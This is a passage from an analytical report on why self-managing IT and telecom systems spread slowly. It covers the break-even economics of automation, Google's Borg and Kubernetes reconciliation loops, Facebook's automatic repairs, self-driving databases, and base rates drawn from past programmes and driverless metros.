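Here N is the number of repetitions, F is the extra fixed time needed to automate the task, m is the time needed to do it once by hand, and a is the time needed for each automated run. For a complex package, F could exceed 100 hours. The researchers estimated m at 10 to 20 hours and a at 1 to 5 hours, mostly for recovering from errors. With F at 100 hours, automation breaks even at between about 5 servers (100/(20 − 1)) and 20 servers (100/(10 − 5)).

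A quarter of the packages went to fewer than 15 servers. Brown and Hellerstein concluded that 15 to 30% of the automated installations might have been cheaper by hand. But they apparently counted packages rather than installations. Packages that went to few servers accounted for few installations, so the actual share was probably much smaller.

The researchers also found that 19% of requested installations failed. At least 7% failed because of problems with the automation system's setup, which would not have arisen in manual work, so a company can't set *a* to zero when it calculates the savings. These figures don't show that automation was less reliable overall, because the researchers gave no failure rate for manual installations.

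### The cost of variety

The same formula applies to networks, where an operator pays the fixed cost again for each family of equipment (devices that accept the same instructions). Suppose connecting one family to the automation software costs $40,000 and each automated change then saves $80 of labour. The connection breaks even after 40,000/80 = 500 changes.

An operator that makes 5,000 changes a year saves $400,000 a year if it automates them all. With four families, it spends $160,000 and recovers the money in about five months. With forty, it spends $1.6 million for the same annual saving and takes four years to recover the money.

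Few operators spread their changes evenly. In the last two rows of the table, the four busiest of the forty families account for 60% of the changes. The final column adds $8,000 a year per family to maintain the connection as the makers update their software.

| Equipment | Changes per family per year | Time to break even | Time to break even with upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four families | 1,250 | 5 months | 5 months |
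| Forty families, equally busy | 125 | 4 years | 20 years |
| The four busiest of forty | 750 | 8 months | 9 months |
| The other 36 | About 56 | 9 years | Never |

A sensible operator in the uneven case would automate the four busiest families, which account for 60% of its changes, and leave the other 36 to its engineers. It would stop there even if it trusted the software completely. Partial automation is common in practice. In Grundemann's (2023) survey of 78 people, the median respondent's network was 40% automated. Beecher (2025), writing to a mailing list for network operators, described the pattern of the past two decades as "Everyone automates some things, nobody automates everything."

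In the same example, if a common interface cut the cost of connecting an equipment family from $40,000 to $4,000, the break-even point would fall to 50 changes. With forty equally busy families, the savings would cover the connection cost in about five months, excluding upkeep. NETCONF and YANG could have had this effect if equipment makers had implemented the same data models.

Automation also shortens waits, which may save more than the reduction in labour. Couch, Wu and Susanto (2005), in *Toward a Cost Model for System Administration*, argued that when a support department has a fixed budget, the cost that varies most is the work and value people lose while they wait for service. If finishing each change sooner is worth another $240 to the operator and its customers, each change saves $320 in total, and even forty equally busy families break even within a year, before counting upkeep.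 An operator that counts only its engineers' hours may reject automation that would have paid for itself.

Engineers spend much of their time on work that configuration software doesn't do. *Automating System Administration* (Brown, Hellerstein and Keller, 2006) cites a survey of 128 administrators who spent about 32% of their time operating systems directly, on tasks such as installing, configuring and debugging, and at least 29% working with other people. Automating all the direct work would free about a third of their time, minus the time they then spent maintaining the automation.

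Operators also take longer to trust automation when their equipment is varied. In the earlier break-even example, an operator with reliable rollback needed 750 clean runs before letting software act unattended. An operator with four equally busy equipment families would collect that many for each family in about seven months. With forty families it would need six years, if success on one maker's equipment is little guide to another's. An operator with mixed equipment may therefore look too cautious because it has too little evidence about any one kind of device.

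Some operators also stop before full autonomy because the last step adds too little return. The IBM Institute for Business Value reported that many parts of networks remain at Level 3 because data gaps or regulatory limits outweigh the extra return from Level 4. Executives at companies at Level 3 or 4 estimated a 19% return on their investment, compared with 13% at companies at lower levels. These figures are self-reported, and companies with the best opportunities may have automated first, so a slower company might not gain as much by catching up.

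### Integration or distrust

TM Forum's December 2024 survey gives the clearest ranking of practical obstacles. Integration across different parts of the network was a serious challenge for 53% of respondents and somewhat of a challenge for another 43%. Lack of budget was a serious challenge for 43%, lack of a defined architecture and a clear path to Level 4 for 34%, immature technology for 29%, and lack of skills for 26%.

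Budget was a serious problem for 42% of respondents at small operators and 27% at large ones, according to TM Forum. The fixed costs in the example would produce such a gap, because a small operator spreads them over fewer changes. But only about 15 respondents seem to have worked for large operators, so the gap could easily be due to chance.

The survey can't show that integration matters more than trust, because its list of obstacles didn't include trust. Brown's 2025 survey of telecom operators is a fairer comparison because it offered both answers. Integration ranked higher, but not by enough to make distrust a minor cause.

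The two answers also overlap. TM Forum blamed the integration problem partly on old systems and partly on "a legacy cultural mindset", so some respondents who chose integration may have been thinking of their colleagues' reluctance. Bain & Company reported that leaders at an industry conference in June 2025 called cultural resistance the main hurdle, while old technology and incompatible suppliers featured prominently in its survey of technology executives. Survey respondents may find it easier to blame equipment than to admit that their own company resists change, but executives speaking at a conference also have reason to blame culture for delays in projects they chose.

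Integration was again the top obstacle in TM Forum's 2026 survey, with 60% of respondents rating it very challenging. More than half gave budget and competing priorities the same rating, and 44% gave it to the lack of a path to Level 4. These figures are higher than in 2024, but they don't show that the obstacles grew, because TM Forum had changed the wording from "serious challenge" to "very challenging". TM Forum also said that fully zero-touch operations still required, among other things, "a willingness to hand real-time control to automated systems".

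Poor integration can cause distrust. Michael Hanson of Verizon told the IBM Institute for Business Value that the company keeps people in the loop until its measurements show that an action consistently has the right result, and then closes the loop. An operator without reliable measurements can't complete that test. Many operators have therefore probably never had to decide whether to trust a closed loop across their whole network, just as few ever had to decide whether to trust the IETF's self-managing routers. The surveys can't rule out that trust will become the main obstacle once the equipment works together.

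### What makers and staff stand to gain

Equipment makers have had little reason to solve the integration problem for their customers. In 2002, Schoenwaelder reported that makers saw no value in making every command-line function available through SNMP, although many had built private SNMP extensions for their own management products. A maker that sells both routers and the software to manage them loses an advantage if a rival's software can manage the routers equally well.

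Operators share some of the responsibility, because they often choose a maker for features that its competitors lack. In feedback for the 2024 workshop, they insisted that standard models must not hide these features. Yet a new feature can't appear in a standard model until several companies agree on how to describe it, and by then the maker may have moved on to the next one. An operator that bought only equipment with full support for standard models would find integration easier but have fewer products to choose from.

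No one is clearly responsible for building the missing tools. Hardaker and Dhody noted that the workshop did not discuss who pays for, develops and maintains tools. An operator that pays for a good open-source adapter helps its competitors as much as itself, so each operator has some reason to wait for another to pay. Ari Banerjee of Netcracker predicted that operators would "keep reinventing integrations" until industry bodies agreed on common foundations.

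The engineers who could build these tools are usually busy running the network. Operators told the workshop's organisers that operations departments are the shortest of time and resources, that network engineers are seldom experienced programmers, and that in-house tools often take years to develop. Grundemann found that 55% of organisations had no staff dedicated to automation. Of the respondents, 65% considered themselves experts in networking, but only 27% in automation.

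Engineers who have spent years learning one maker's commands also stand to lose from a change. The new models are hard to navigate, even for people who know which command they would type, so engineers work more slowly and make more mistakes in the first months. Bain & Company found that most of the operators it surveyed aimed to cut operating costs by around 30% by 2028. Staff can reasonably suspect that some of the savings will come from their jobs, yet the company depends on them to correct the inventories, write the adapters and explain undocumented exceptions.

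## Self-management in cloud data centres and databases

The largest internet companies handed part of this work to software early. *Large-scale cluster management at Google with Borg* (Verma, Pedrosa and colleagues, 2015) describes Borg, the system that places, starts and restarts Google's programs. Google had by then used Borg for more than a decade, so it dates from around the time IBM was building Unity. With Borg, one engineer could manage tens of thousands of machines.

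Google disclosed little about Borg for years. According to The Next Platform (2016), Google's John Wilkes described some of it in a talk in November 2013, and the detailed paper followed in April 2015. Borg was already running in 2010, when *Fulfilling the vision of autonomic computing* judged that the original vision remained unfulfilled. Published research can understate how far self-management has spread, because a company can automate its own data centres without telling anyone.

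### The reconciliation loop

Engineers who use Borg declare the result they want, such as ten running copies of a web program. Software then repeatedly compares this desired state with what it observes and corrects any difference. In *Borg, Omega, and Kubernetes*, Burns, Grant and colleagues (2016) call this a reconciliation loop. Kubernetes, the open-source system that Google launched in 2014, works the same way, and its documentation gives a room thermostat as an example of such a loop (*Controllers*). Both systems run programs in containers, which package a program with nearly everything it needs so that it can run on almost any machine.

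Suppose an online shop has declared ten copies of its web program in Kubernetes, and a server running one of them loses power. With the default settings, the loop works like this:

1. Observe. Working servers send regular signals, and a controller checks each server's state every five seconds. After 40 seconds without a signal, the limit given in Kubernetes' *Node Status*, the controller marks the server's condition as unknown.
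2. Wait. The controller allows Kubernetes' default of five more minutes, in case the server or its connection recovers.
3. Compare. The controller then starts removing the programs assigned to that server. Another controller finds nine copies of the web program where the shop declared ten.
4. Correct. That controller requests a tenth copy, and a scheduler picks a healthy server with enough room for it.

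Nobody approves the replacement, so this is a closed loop. Nobody has found out why the server failed either, which is the main difference from the loop that IBM designed:

| Step | IBM's control loop | Reconciliation loop |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Collect response times, memory use and errors | Count the working copies |
| Analyse | Find the cause by comparing with earlier faults | Subtract the observed number from the declared one |
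| Plan | Choose a repair that fits the cause | Choose a server with room |
| Execute | Change the faulty system | Start a new copy elsewhere |

Reconciliation mostly avoids diagnosis, the step that had no counterpart in Horn's telephone exchange. It fails when the fault is in the program itself, because a fresh copy will have the same bug. Borg avoids putting a program back on a machine if running it there has caused crashes, but an engineer still has to fix the bug.

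The loop also tolerates failures of its own software. Burns and colleagues explain that a controller acts on what it currently observes, so it can restart after a crash and continue. The AWS outage of 2025, by contrast, began when a program applied an outdated plan.

An unnecessary restart usually costs very little. Suppose an engineer's check costs $20 and an unnecessary restart wastes $5 of work. Skipping the check saves the company at least $15 each time, even if the check would have caught a mistake every time. The company therefore doesn't need a four-year trial, or any trial, to justify unattended restarts.

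That reasoning holds when one server stops responding, but not when thousands do at once. Borg can't distinguish a mass failure of machines from a broken network connection to healthy ones, so Google limits how fast Borg restarts their programs on other machines. If the original machines reconnect, Borg stops the duplicates.

### Automatic scaling

Amazon introduced automatic scaling for its rental servers in May 2009. A customer sets a minimum, a maximum and a rule, and software adds or removes servers as demand changes. Kubernetes has a similar function, horizontal autoscaling, which changes the number of copies of a program. The basic calculation multiplies the current number of copies by the ratio of actual load to target load. If four copies are using 90% of their processor allowance and the target is 60%, the program needs 4 × 90/60 = 6 copies. The autoscaler raises the declared number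 to six, and the reconciliation loop starts two more.

This does much of what Unity's resource arbiter does, but with far less information, because it needs no utility function or model of response times. Without these, it has no good way to choose between two applications that both need the last server, but a company that can rent another server rarely has to make that choice. Google does have to make it inside its own data centres, where Borg can stop a low-priority job to make room for a higher-priority one.

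Kubernetes is now the standard way to run containers. CNCF (2026), the foundation that hosts the project, reported that 82% of container users run it in production. Autoscaling spread more gradually. Datadog's *Container Report 2021* found that about 40% of organisations with Kubernetes scaled their programs horizontally. Its later *10 insights on real-world container use* put the share above half, and its *State of Containers and Serverless* put it at over 64% in late 2025. Datadog sells monitoring software and counts only its own customers, who use the cloud more than most companies do, so the share among all businesses is probably lower.

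Even here, more than a third of the organisations had not adopted autoscaling 16 years after Amazon launched it. Some programs have steady traffic and don't need it, but Datadog found that 46% of the workloads without it had several large spikes in processor use each day.

Companies that use autoscaling let the software make only a narrow decision about how many copies of a program to run. In four out of five cases, the software bases that decision only on processor or memory use. Staff still decide how much processor capacity and memory each copy may request. Most workloads use less than half the memory and less than a quarter of the processor capacity they request, often because teams want a safety margin.

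### Facebook's automatic repairs

Facebook introduced its repair software, Facebook Auto-Remediation (FBAR), in 2011. It began as scripts that one engineer wrote to save time. An early account from Facebook describes how FBAR handles a web server with a failed disk. Monitoring software raises an alert, and FBAR confirms the damage, takes the server out of service and requests a new disk. A technician replaces the disk and marks the job as done. FBAR then tests the server and returns it to service.

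At that time two engineers maintained FBAR, which managed more than half of Facebook's infrastructure and, by the company's estimate, did the work of about 200 administrators. Like Horn's forecast of a labour shortage, that estimate assumes people would otherwise have done all the work by hand. Without FBAR, Facebook might have left some faults unrepaired or bought more servers. But even a tenth of the claimed saving would be the work of 20 administrators, ten times the number of engineers who maintained the system.

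The company later extended automatic repair to its network. In *A Large Scale Study of Data Center Network Reliability*, Meza, Xu and colleagues (2018) published results for one month, April 2018:

| Device | Job | Share of faults that software repaired | Average wait | Average repair time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rack switch | Connects the servers in one rack | 99.7% | 1 day | 3 seconds |
| Fabric switch | Connects the racks | 99.5% | 3 days | 4 seconds |
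| Core device | Connects data centres | 75% | 4 minutes | 30 seconds |

These are the best published figures for unattended repair on a live network, but most of the faults were simple. Half of the repairs involved turning a port off and on again, and another 32% involved restarting the service that handles configuration files. The repair total also includes fan failures and unresponsive devices (8.5%), for which the software only collected details and called a technician, so 99.7% probably overstates the share of faults that needed no person.

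Automating switch repairs at Facebook saved much more labour than time. Horn had argued that systems need faster responses than people can give, but Facebook let most of these repairs wait for a day or more. They weren't urgent because the network had enough other paths, or the servers had enough copies elsewhere.

Facebook's repair tools left 25% of faults unrepaired on core devices and 0.3% on rack switches. Meza and colleagues attribute the gap to outside manufacturers' software, which runs on many core devices and is incompatible with the tools. Core devices also do a different job from rack switches, so the comparison is imperfect, but it shows that integration was a problem even at a company with plenty of money and skilled engineers.

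Facebook's own hardware causes a milder version of the problem. Facebook (2020) explained that new equipment fails in new ways, and that technicians must diagnose those faults until engineers write rules for them. The company trained a model on past repairs to suggest new ones. How confident the model must be depends on how much harm the wrong repair would do, and the company prefers to try a restart before anyone replaces a part. When Meta (2022) described its repair system, FBAR was still in use and technicians still handled some hardware faults.

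### Google's zero-touch network

Google applied the idea of a declared state to whole networks. *The Zero Touch Network* (2016), published a year before ETSI's zero-touch group was formed, describes a network in which engineers state what they want and software derives the settings for each device. It blocks operations that break the network's policies. If the network behaves unexpectedly during a change, the software stops the change and restores the earlier state.

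Many of Google's past network failures had happened during planned work, but the company also concluded that it should change the network more often, because its engineers had come to think that continuous small changes were safer than occasional large ones. The break-even calculation partly supports this view, since it favours frequent, low-risk tasks.

The 2016 paper's abstract says that all network operations are automated, but Google's later outages showed that the safeguards were incomplete. More recently, Fierce Network reported in *Google Cloud opens up its network automation playbook for telcos* that Google executives said the company was "well on its way" to fully autonomous operation of its fibre backbone, which implies that the backbone was not yet fully autonomous. Google's several networks may not all have reached the same stage, but "zero-touch" evidently described a design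 goal as well as a result.

### What made it easier

In his 2011 keynote for IBM, Kephart said that Google, Amazon and Facebook could "get away with highly standardized and homogeneous environments". He also thought cloud computing might put more pressure on providers to make their systems self-managing, because their outages would be more embarrassing and costly.

The equipment was less uniform than this suggests, since machines in a single Borg cluster differed in processor, memory, disks and speed. Borg hid most of these differences from its users, and containers let Google run only a few versions of its operating system across all its machines. Programs therefore ran under nearly the same conditions everywhere. Common YANG models were meant to give network operators a similar benefit. But hiding differences takes continuing work. Meta (2024) still listed the variety of its network platforms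 as a challenge, because that variety requires extensive health checks to catch bad changes.

Owning the software helped as well. Facebook engineers Burkov, Eckert and colleagues complained that manufacturers' switch software was closed, had more features than any one customer would use, and might not meet the needs of a large data centre, so Facebook wrote its own. When one of its older switches stopped responding, a person had to turn it off and on, but management software could restart the newer ones. Meza and colleagues found 2.8 times as many incidents in the older type of network as in the newer type. The newer networks also had a different layout, so the difference can't be attributed to automatic repair alone.

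All these loops need spare capacity. If ten servers share the work at 80% of their capacity and one fails, the other nine run at 89%. If only two servers share it at 80% and one fails, the other would have to run at 160%. A big company can also use its spare capacity while nothing is failing. Google runs work that can wait on idle capacity, and Verma and colleagues estimated that keeping such work on separate machines would require 20 to 30% more machines in a typical cluster. An operator with a single cable to a small town has no comparable spare capacity.

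When Facebook's repair tools took several servers out of service in parallel, each repair could find a replacement server, but together the repairs could leave the service short of capacity. Facebook therefore added a check of how much capacity would remain after the whole group of repairs. If too little would remain, the software stops and people take over.

Finally, these companies could try a change on a small scale and reverse it. Borg normally updates a program a few copies at a time. Engineers can set a limit on how many copies an update may disturb, and they can easily undo an update until it is complete. At Facebook, engineers reviewed every change to the network's configuration and usually tried it on a few devices before releasing it everywhere.

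Through that review, people still approved each new declared state once, and software then took thousands of individual actions to reach and maintain it. Supervising this way takes much less work than approving each restart, but it also makes a mistake in the declaration more serious, as Kephart and Chess had warned in 2003.

### Databases as a mixed case

Copies of a web program are interchangeable, but a database holds information that customers need to keep, and its copies must stay up to date. Under Facebook's maintenance rules, a web server can be out of service for any length of time if enough others remain. A copy of a busy MySQL database can catch up after a brief power cut, but it may fall so far behind during hours without a network connection that the company should replace it before the outage.

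Software now handles much of this work. In *The feedback loops behind Kubernetes*, Arslan, an engineer at the database company PlanetScale, describes controllers that apply the reconciliation loop to PostgreSQL and MySQL databases. Databases are the most common type of container workload in Datadog's data, but that doesn't mean they tune themselves. The most popular of them, Redis, often holds temporary data that a company can rebuild.

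Self-driving databases were supposed to go further than DB2's advisers in tuning. Automatic indexing in Microsoft's Azure SQL Database is one successful example. An index helps a database find rows quickly, but it takes up space and slows down changes to the data. Azure can create an index, compare performance before and after, and remove the index if performance got worse. Customers can choose to receive only recommendations. Indexing suits a closed loop because removing an index doesn't delete the customer's data, and because Microsoft runs the service and can measure the result.

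In 2017, Oracle announced a database that it advertised as "self-driving". The product runs on hardware that Oracle designs. It automates tuning, backups, security updates and scaling, which make up much of a database administrator's routine work. People still decide what information to store, who may see it and what the applications should do with it. "Self-driving" suggests more independence than that, although the product is a real advance on software that only gives advice.

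Andy Pavlo and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University proposed a more ambitious system, also in 2017. Their database would forecast its workload, estimate the benefit of possible changes and make them before they were needed. The design is close to IBM's full loop, including analysis and planning, and it needs the accurate models that IBM's researchers had found hard to build. Pavlo also co-founded OtterTune, which used machine learning to tune other companies' databases until it closed in 2024.

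OtterTune's closure is weak evidence about whether its technology worked, since start-ups fail for many reasons. But the company was in a harder position than Microsoft or Oracle. It owned neither the databases nor the cloud they ran on, so it could adjust only what their makers exposed, and its customers had to trust an outside company with important systems. Cloud providers could also include tuning in a service customers already paid for.

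### What software took over

By the 2020s, software at well-equipped companies did a good deal unattended, but people kept a share of nearly every job:

| Job | What software does unattended | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Server failures | Moves programs to healthy servers | Replace parts and fix bugs |
| Changes in demand | Adds and removes copies | Set targets, limits and the size of each copy |
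| Switch faults | Restarts ports and services | Investigate unfamiliar faults |
| New versions and settings | Introduces them in stages | Write and review them |
| New services | Finds room and starts the programs | Configure them and connect them to other services |
| Database upkeep | Creates indexes and applies updates in some products | Design the data and its uses |

Software made the least progress on configuration, one of IBM's four original aims. Burns and colleagues wrote in 2016 that Google had spent more thought and code on configuration than on any other problem in managing containers, and still had no good answer. A new service usually depends on several others, for storage, monitoring or billing, but almost no system recorded those dependencies, so software couldn't set up the connections automatically. Engineers also have to configure controllers so that no two manage the same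 containers.

### Success under another name, or an easier problem

There is a good case that IBM's vision succeeded and that people stopped calling it autonomic computing. The reconciliation loop is a control loop that follows goals set by people, and Burns and colleagues describe its automatic restarts as "self-healing". Some of the same people were involved in both efforts. Wilkes, who worked on Borg, sat on the steering committee of the autonomic computing conference in 2011. Joseph Hellerstein, who had studied the cost of automation at IBM and was at Google by then, was one of that year's chairs. In a talk, Wilkes (2015) recommended declaring intents over exposing mechanisms, which was close to what Kephart and his colleagues had wanted a decade earlier.

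But IBM had set out to manage whatever mix of machines a customer owned, from many makers, and to diagnose their faults. Google and Facebook first removed much of the variety, then replaced faulty parts without diagnosing them. Mark Fussell of the software company Diagrid points out in *The Kubernetes Control Loop Changed the Question* (2026) that a developer writes a controller's logic in advance, so the controller can't produce a new kind of action when it meets a new kind of problem. IBM's planned manager was supposed to work out more of its response itself.

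The second account explains more of the evidence. It fits Facebook's lower repair rate on equipment with outside software, the weak progress on configuration, and the greater difficulty of databases. It also explains why telecom operators, which had many of the same ideas, got less from them. But smaller companies can benefit from the simplification too. A business with a few dozen rented servers can put its programs in containers and get much the same automatic replacement that Google built for itself. Adapting its programs takes real work, but it doesn't have to wait for every equipment maker to agree.

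## Base rates that can be drawn from the record

Google and Facebook handed routine repairs to software early, while most telecom operators still leave most decisions to people. A forecaster who knew only one of these histories would misjudge the other. Reference-class forecasting is meant to prevent such mistakes. The forecaster collects similar past cases, called the reference class, and works out how often or how quickly they succeeded. The forecaster uses this base rate as a first estimate for a new case, then adjusts it for known differences.

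People planning a project tend to consider only the steps they can foresee, so they leave out most of the delays. The history of earlier projects includes delays of every kind. TM Forum's over-optimistic respondents would probably have made more accurate forecasts by assuming that next year would resemble last year. But a base rate can depend heavily on which cases are chosen and how success is defined, so both choices need to be open to inspection.

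### Six programmes

The cases below are organised efforts, each with a public goal, to make computer systems or telecom networks run themselves.

| Programme | Start | Stated target | What success would mean | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM's autonomic computing | 2001 | Self-management across machines from many makers; no date | Customers set goals and the whole system runs itself | Not achieved; features work inside single products |
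| Self-organising mobile networks | 2008 | Automatic set-up, tuning and repair; no date | Operators let these functions act unattended | Achieved for neighbour lists; unfinished for repair |
| The IETF's autonomic networking | 2014 | Core protocols submitted for approval by April 2016 | Routers from different makers join and coordinate by themselves | Standards published in 2021; wide use unfinished |
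| AT&T's move to software | By 2016 | 75% of the network by 2020 | AT&T reaches 75% | Achieved by AT&T's count |
| ETSI's zero-touch group | 2017 | All operational tasks, ideally 100%; no date | Operators run services with no manual steps | Unfinished |
| Telecom autonomy levels | 2019 | Level 4 by 2025, in pledges from 2023 | Software decides and acts in most operations | Achieved for some jobs; unfinished for whole networks |

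The IETF's date comes from drafts of its working group's charter, which also scheduled two trial applications for September 2016. IBM seems never to have set a date. Ganek and Corbi called IBM's plan "an evolution, not a revolution" and wanted customers to keep the systems they had.

An unfinished programme shows only that success takes longer than the time so far, which is 25 years for IBM's full goal and seven for TM Forum's levels. It has not necessarily failed. Leaving such programmes out would make the average time to success too short, because the slowest programmes are the ones still running.

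### What counts as success

Five of the six programmes met the easiest standard, a working product. Datamation's *IBM spruces up autonomic computing offerings* described an IBM feature that added servers to an application within minutes when demand rose, then returned them to their earlier work. Even the IETF's design reached customers through Cisco's early version. The exception is ETSI's group, which writes specifications and leaves the products to others.

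Three programmes clearly put at least one unattended task into regular use on live systems. IBM's DB2 reallocated its own memory, 4G base stations added their own neighbours, and several operators now run Level 4 systems for single jobs. AT&T may be a fourth, since it built its platform for closed loops, but its 75% target doesn't show whether it regularly ran any task unattended.

| Standard of success | Programmes that clearly met it | Share |
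|---|---|---|
| A working product | 5 of 6 | 83% |
| One unattended task in regular use | 3 of 6 | 50% |
| Most operations at Level 4 or the equivalent | 0 of 6 | 0% |

Two people could therefore agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether self-management usually succeeds.

China Mobile's record contains the same disagreement. In TM Forum's *China Mobile aims for widespread network autonomy by 2025*, Lingli Deng of China Mobile said the company was aiming for Level 4 by 2025 "for almost all the services" it provided. Its average level was then 2.85. In *China Mobile*, an STL Partners case study, Martin counted 13 Level 4 scenarios that the company had publicised by June 2025. Developing Telecoms' *China Mobile's EVP Li Huidi* describes an upgrade of 21 scenarios to Level 4 as still in progress.

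China Mobile has clearly automated more than one task. Its network operations centres reached Level 4 after more than a year of work in two provinces, and it then began to copy the system nationwide, according to TM Forum's *China Mobile achieves Level 4 AN in network operation center*. The system saved work equivalent to 5,500 people a year, about 10% of the workforce in the areas concerned. That is a large saving, but about nine-tenths of the work remained, so China Mobile probably missed its target of "almost all the services".

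Level 5 would be an unfair standard. Deng doubted that operators would ever use it on live networks, because they would not want to exclude people completely. If customers don't want a level of autonomy, its absence is weak evidence that it is hard to build.

### Extending the line from 19% to 21%

TM Forum's surveys seem to allow a more direct forecast. Fierce Network reported that the share of respondents whose companies were at Level 3 or above rose from 19% to 21% in a year. If it keeps rising by two points a year, it will reach 50% in (50 − 21)/2 = 14.5 years, around 2040.

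New technologies often spread along an S-shaped logistic curve instead, slowly at first, fastest around the halfway point, and slowly again near the end. On this curve, ln(s/(1 − s)), where s is the share of adopters, rises by the same amount every year. It rose by 0.125, from −1.450 at 19% to −1.325 at 21%. It reaches zero when half have adopted, so the logistic forecast for reaching half is 1.325/0.125, or about 11 years.

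Neither forecast is reliable. TM Forum published the two surveys about 15 months apart, and using that interval instead of a year lengthens the forecasts to about 18 and 13 years. Sampling error matters much more. The standard error measures how far a share typically varies by chance. For a share s in a random sample of n companies, it is √(s(1 − s)/n), which gives 4.3 percentage points for the 19% (82 companies) and 4.6 for the 21% (80 companies).

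The errors combine when one share is subtracted from the other, so the standard error of the change is √(4.3² + 4.6²), or 6.3 points. A 95% range for the change runs from a fall of about 10 points to a rise of about 14. That range includes both a rise fast enough for half of companies to reach Level 3 in two years and no change at all, in which case half would never reach it.

Even this range assumes a random sample, but TM Forum's respondents were not chosen at random. TM Forum noted that some people answer its surveys every year but many respondents are new, so a change in who replies can look like progress. Webb's 21% from spring 2025 is as consistent with a small jump followed by a standstill as with steady growth.

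A longer period gives a steadier estimate. In early 2020 none of TM Forum's respondents reported Level 3, and the share has since risen 21 points in about six years, or 3.5 points a year. At that pace it would reach 50% around 2034. The rise is too large to be chance, although TM Forum changed its definition of Level 3 in that time. People still make some of the decisions at Level 3, so reaching 50% would not mean that half of operators let software run their networks.

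### Deadlines met and missed

Deadlines are easier to score than general goals. Five had passed by December 2026:

| Target | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| IETF: submit the core protocols for approval | April 2016 | Missed |
| AT&T: 75% of the network in software | 2020 | Met |
| About 40% of operators in TM Forum's 2020 survey: a clear path to Level 4 within four years | 2024 | Missed; 5% claimed Level 4 |
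| 31 operators and suppliers: Level 4 | 2025 | Missed for whole networks |
| China Mobile: Level 4 for almost all services | 2025 | Probably missed |

The survey answer is more an expectation than a commitment, but it is counted as a target here because it had a date and an outcome. On that count, operators and suppliers met one target in five.

With so few cases, the raw share of successes is a poor forecast, because a record with no successes would imply that success is impossible. Laplace's rule of succession avoids this by estimating the chance of success on the next attempt as (s + 1)/(n + 2), after s successes in n attempts. One success in five attempts gives 2/7, or 29%. The earlier calculation of how many clean runs an operator needs applied the same rule to harmful errors.

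The estimate depends on how one scores two of the targets. AT&T's target did not concern unattended action. If it is excluded, none of the remaining four targets was met, which gives an estimate of 1/6, or 17%. However, some operators did keep the 2025 pledges under TM Forum's narrower reading of them. If the pledges are counted as met and AT&T's target is included, two of the five targets were met, which gives 3/7, or 43%.

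These targets aren't independent either. China Mobile was among the companies that made the joint pledge, and the same operators probably answered some of TM Forum's surveys. If the three Level 4 targets count as one miss and the IETF's as another, the estimate is 25%. That figure comes mostly from the formula, which gives 50% before any evidence. Even four independent misses would be compatible with a true success rate as high as 45%.

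Organisations can also move their deadlines. The IETF's *Autonomic Networking Integrated Model and Approach* page shows that in July 2019 the working group postponed the submission of GRASP's programming interface from April 2019 to March 2020. Scoring the group only against its latest dates would make it look more punctual than it was.

Several predictions are still open. In a 2021 survey by TM Forum, 54% of respondents were sure that their companies would deploy large-scale, fully autonomous networks within ten years, by 2031, and another 34% thought it possible. Respondents also estimated that they were a little over 40% of the way to their goals and expected to be about two-thirds of the way by 2026, but that prediction can't be scored because nobody defined how to measure progress.

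Other forecasts can be checked only against a later survey that asked the same question. In *Predicts 2017*, Gartner forecast that the share of network teams working mainly through the command line would fall from 85% at the end of 2016 to 30% by 2020. Engineers at the Internet Architecture Board's 2024 workshop still ranked the command line among their most popular tools. This suggests that Gartner was too optimistic, but the workshop's survey was not designed to test the forecast.

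Gartner also expected more than 1,000 large enterprises to use intent-based networking by 2020, up from fewer than 15, according to the IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Gartner Analysis & Predictions*. Mobile Europe's *A third of IT leaders expect fully intent-based networks by 2021* reports that 35% of the 2,000 people Cisco surveyed expected their own networks to be fully intent-based within two years. Leaving these forecasts out of the count is safer than guessing how they turned out.

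### The bias towards slow cases

Choosing programmes known for slow progress biases the base rate towards slow progress. Successful self-management is also harder to find, because it often goes by other names.

Suppose ten of twenty self-management programmes succeed. People remember nine of the ten failures as attempts at self-management, but come to see seven of the ten successes as ordinary features. A researcher who searches for self-managing systems then finds three successes and nine failures, a success rate of 25% when the true rate is 50%. The record can also overstate the success rate, because companies seldom publish accounts of internal projects they abandon.

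Google's Borg, Facebook's repair software and Amazon's automatic scaling each put at least one unattended task into regular use. Adding these three fast cases raises the count of successes from three in six to six in nine, and Laplace's estimate from 50% to 64%. For most operations at Level 4 or the equivalent, the estimate is 13% without the fast cases. Adding them raises it to 27% if Google and Facebook count as successes, which is generous because people there still did a lot of work.

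The fast cases are well known because they worked, so adding them to the slow ones doesn't produce a random sample, and the higher figures aren't necessarily more accurate. The two sets give a rough range, and a forecaster has to decide which set a new case resembles more.

### Driverless metro lines

Metro operators have also had to decide whether to run trains without a driver at the controls. *Global Metro Figures 2024* (2025), from the International Association of Public Transport (UITP), dates the first driverless lines to 1981. The world had 205 kilometres of them in 2000 and 2,279 at the end of 2023.

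How widespread driverless metros are depends on the measure. By 2023, 30% of cities with a metro had at least one driverless line, but these lines made up 14% of all metro lines and only 11% of total length. The 30% figure is accurate but would mislead a reader who took it to mean that whole networks were driverless.

To automate an existing metro line, the operator must upgrade the signalling, modify or replace the trains, and install barriers between platforms and tracks, according to International Railway Journal's *UITP forecasts 2200km of automated metros by 2025*. UITP thought the investment could pay for itself within a decade if the operator waited until the old equipment was due for replacement. Telecom operators with old support systems face a similar choice.

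New lines avoid the cost of conversion, and UITP expected full automation to become the mainstream design for them, but it hadn't by 2023. Between 2013 and 2023 the world's metros grew by about 9,500 kilometres and driverless lines grew by about 1,600, equal to 17% of the total growth. In the last three years of that period the figure was 32%. Both figures slightly overstate the share of new lines that were driverless, because some of the driverless growth came from conversions. The share is clearly rising, but most builders of new lines did not choose full automation.

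The industry's forecasts of automated metro growth had mixed results. Intelligent Transport's *Automated metros experience surge in global growth*, published when the total was 789 kilometres, reported UITP's estimate of 2,200 kilometres by 2025. The total reached that level about two years early. UITP's *World Report on Metro Automation* (2020) later forecast that the 2018 total of 1,026 kilometres would triple by 2023 if confirmed projects kept to schedule, but it reached only 2.2 times the 2018 level. A field with slow adoption can still meet some of its targets, particularly when the forecast allows for late projects.

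A metro is in some ways easier to automate than a telecom network, because it runs on its own track and a city can order the trains, signals and platform doors for a new line together. But an error can kill passengers, so metro operators have more reason to be cautious. The comparison therefore mainly shows that a technology can work for four decades and still run only a small share of the systems it could run.

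### Rates for tasks, domains and organisations

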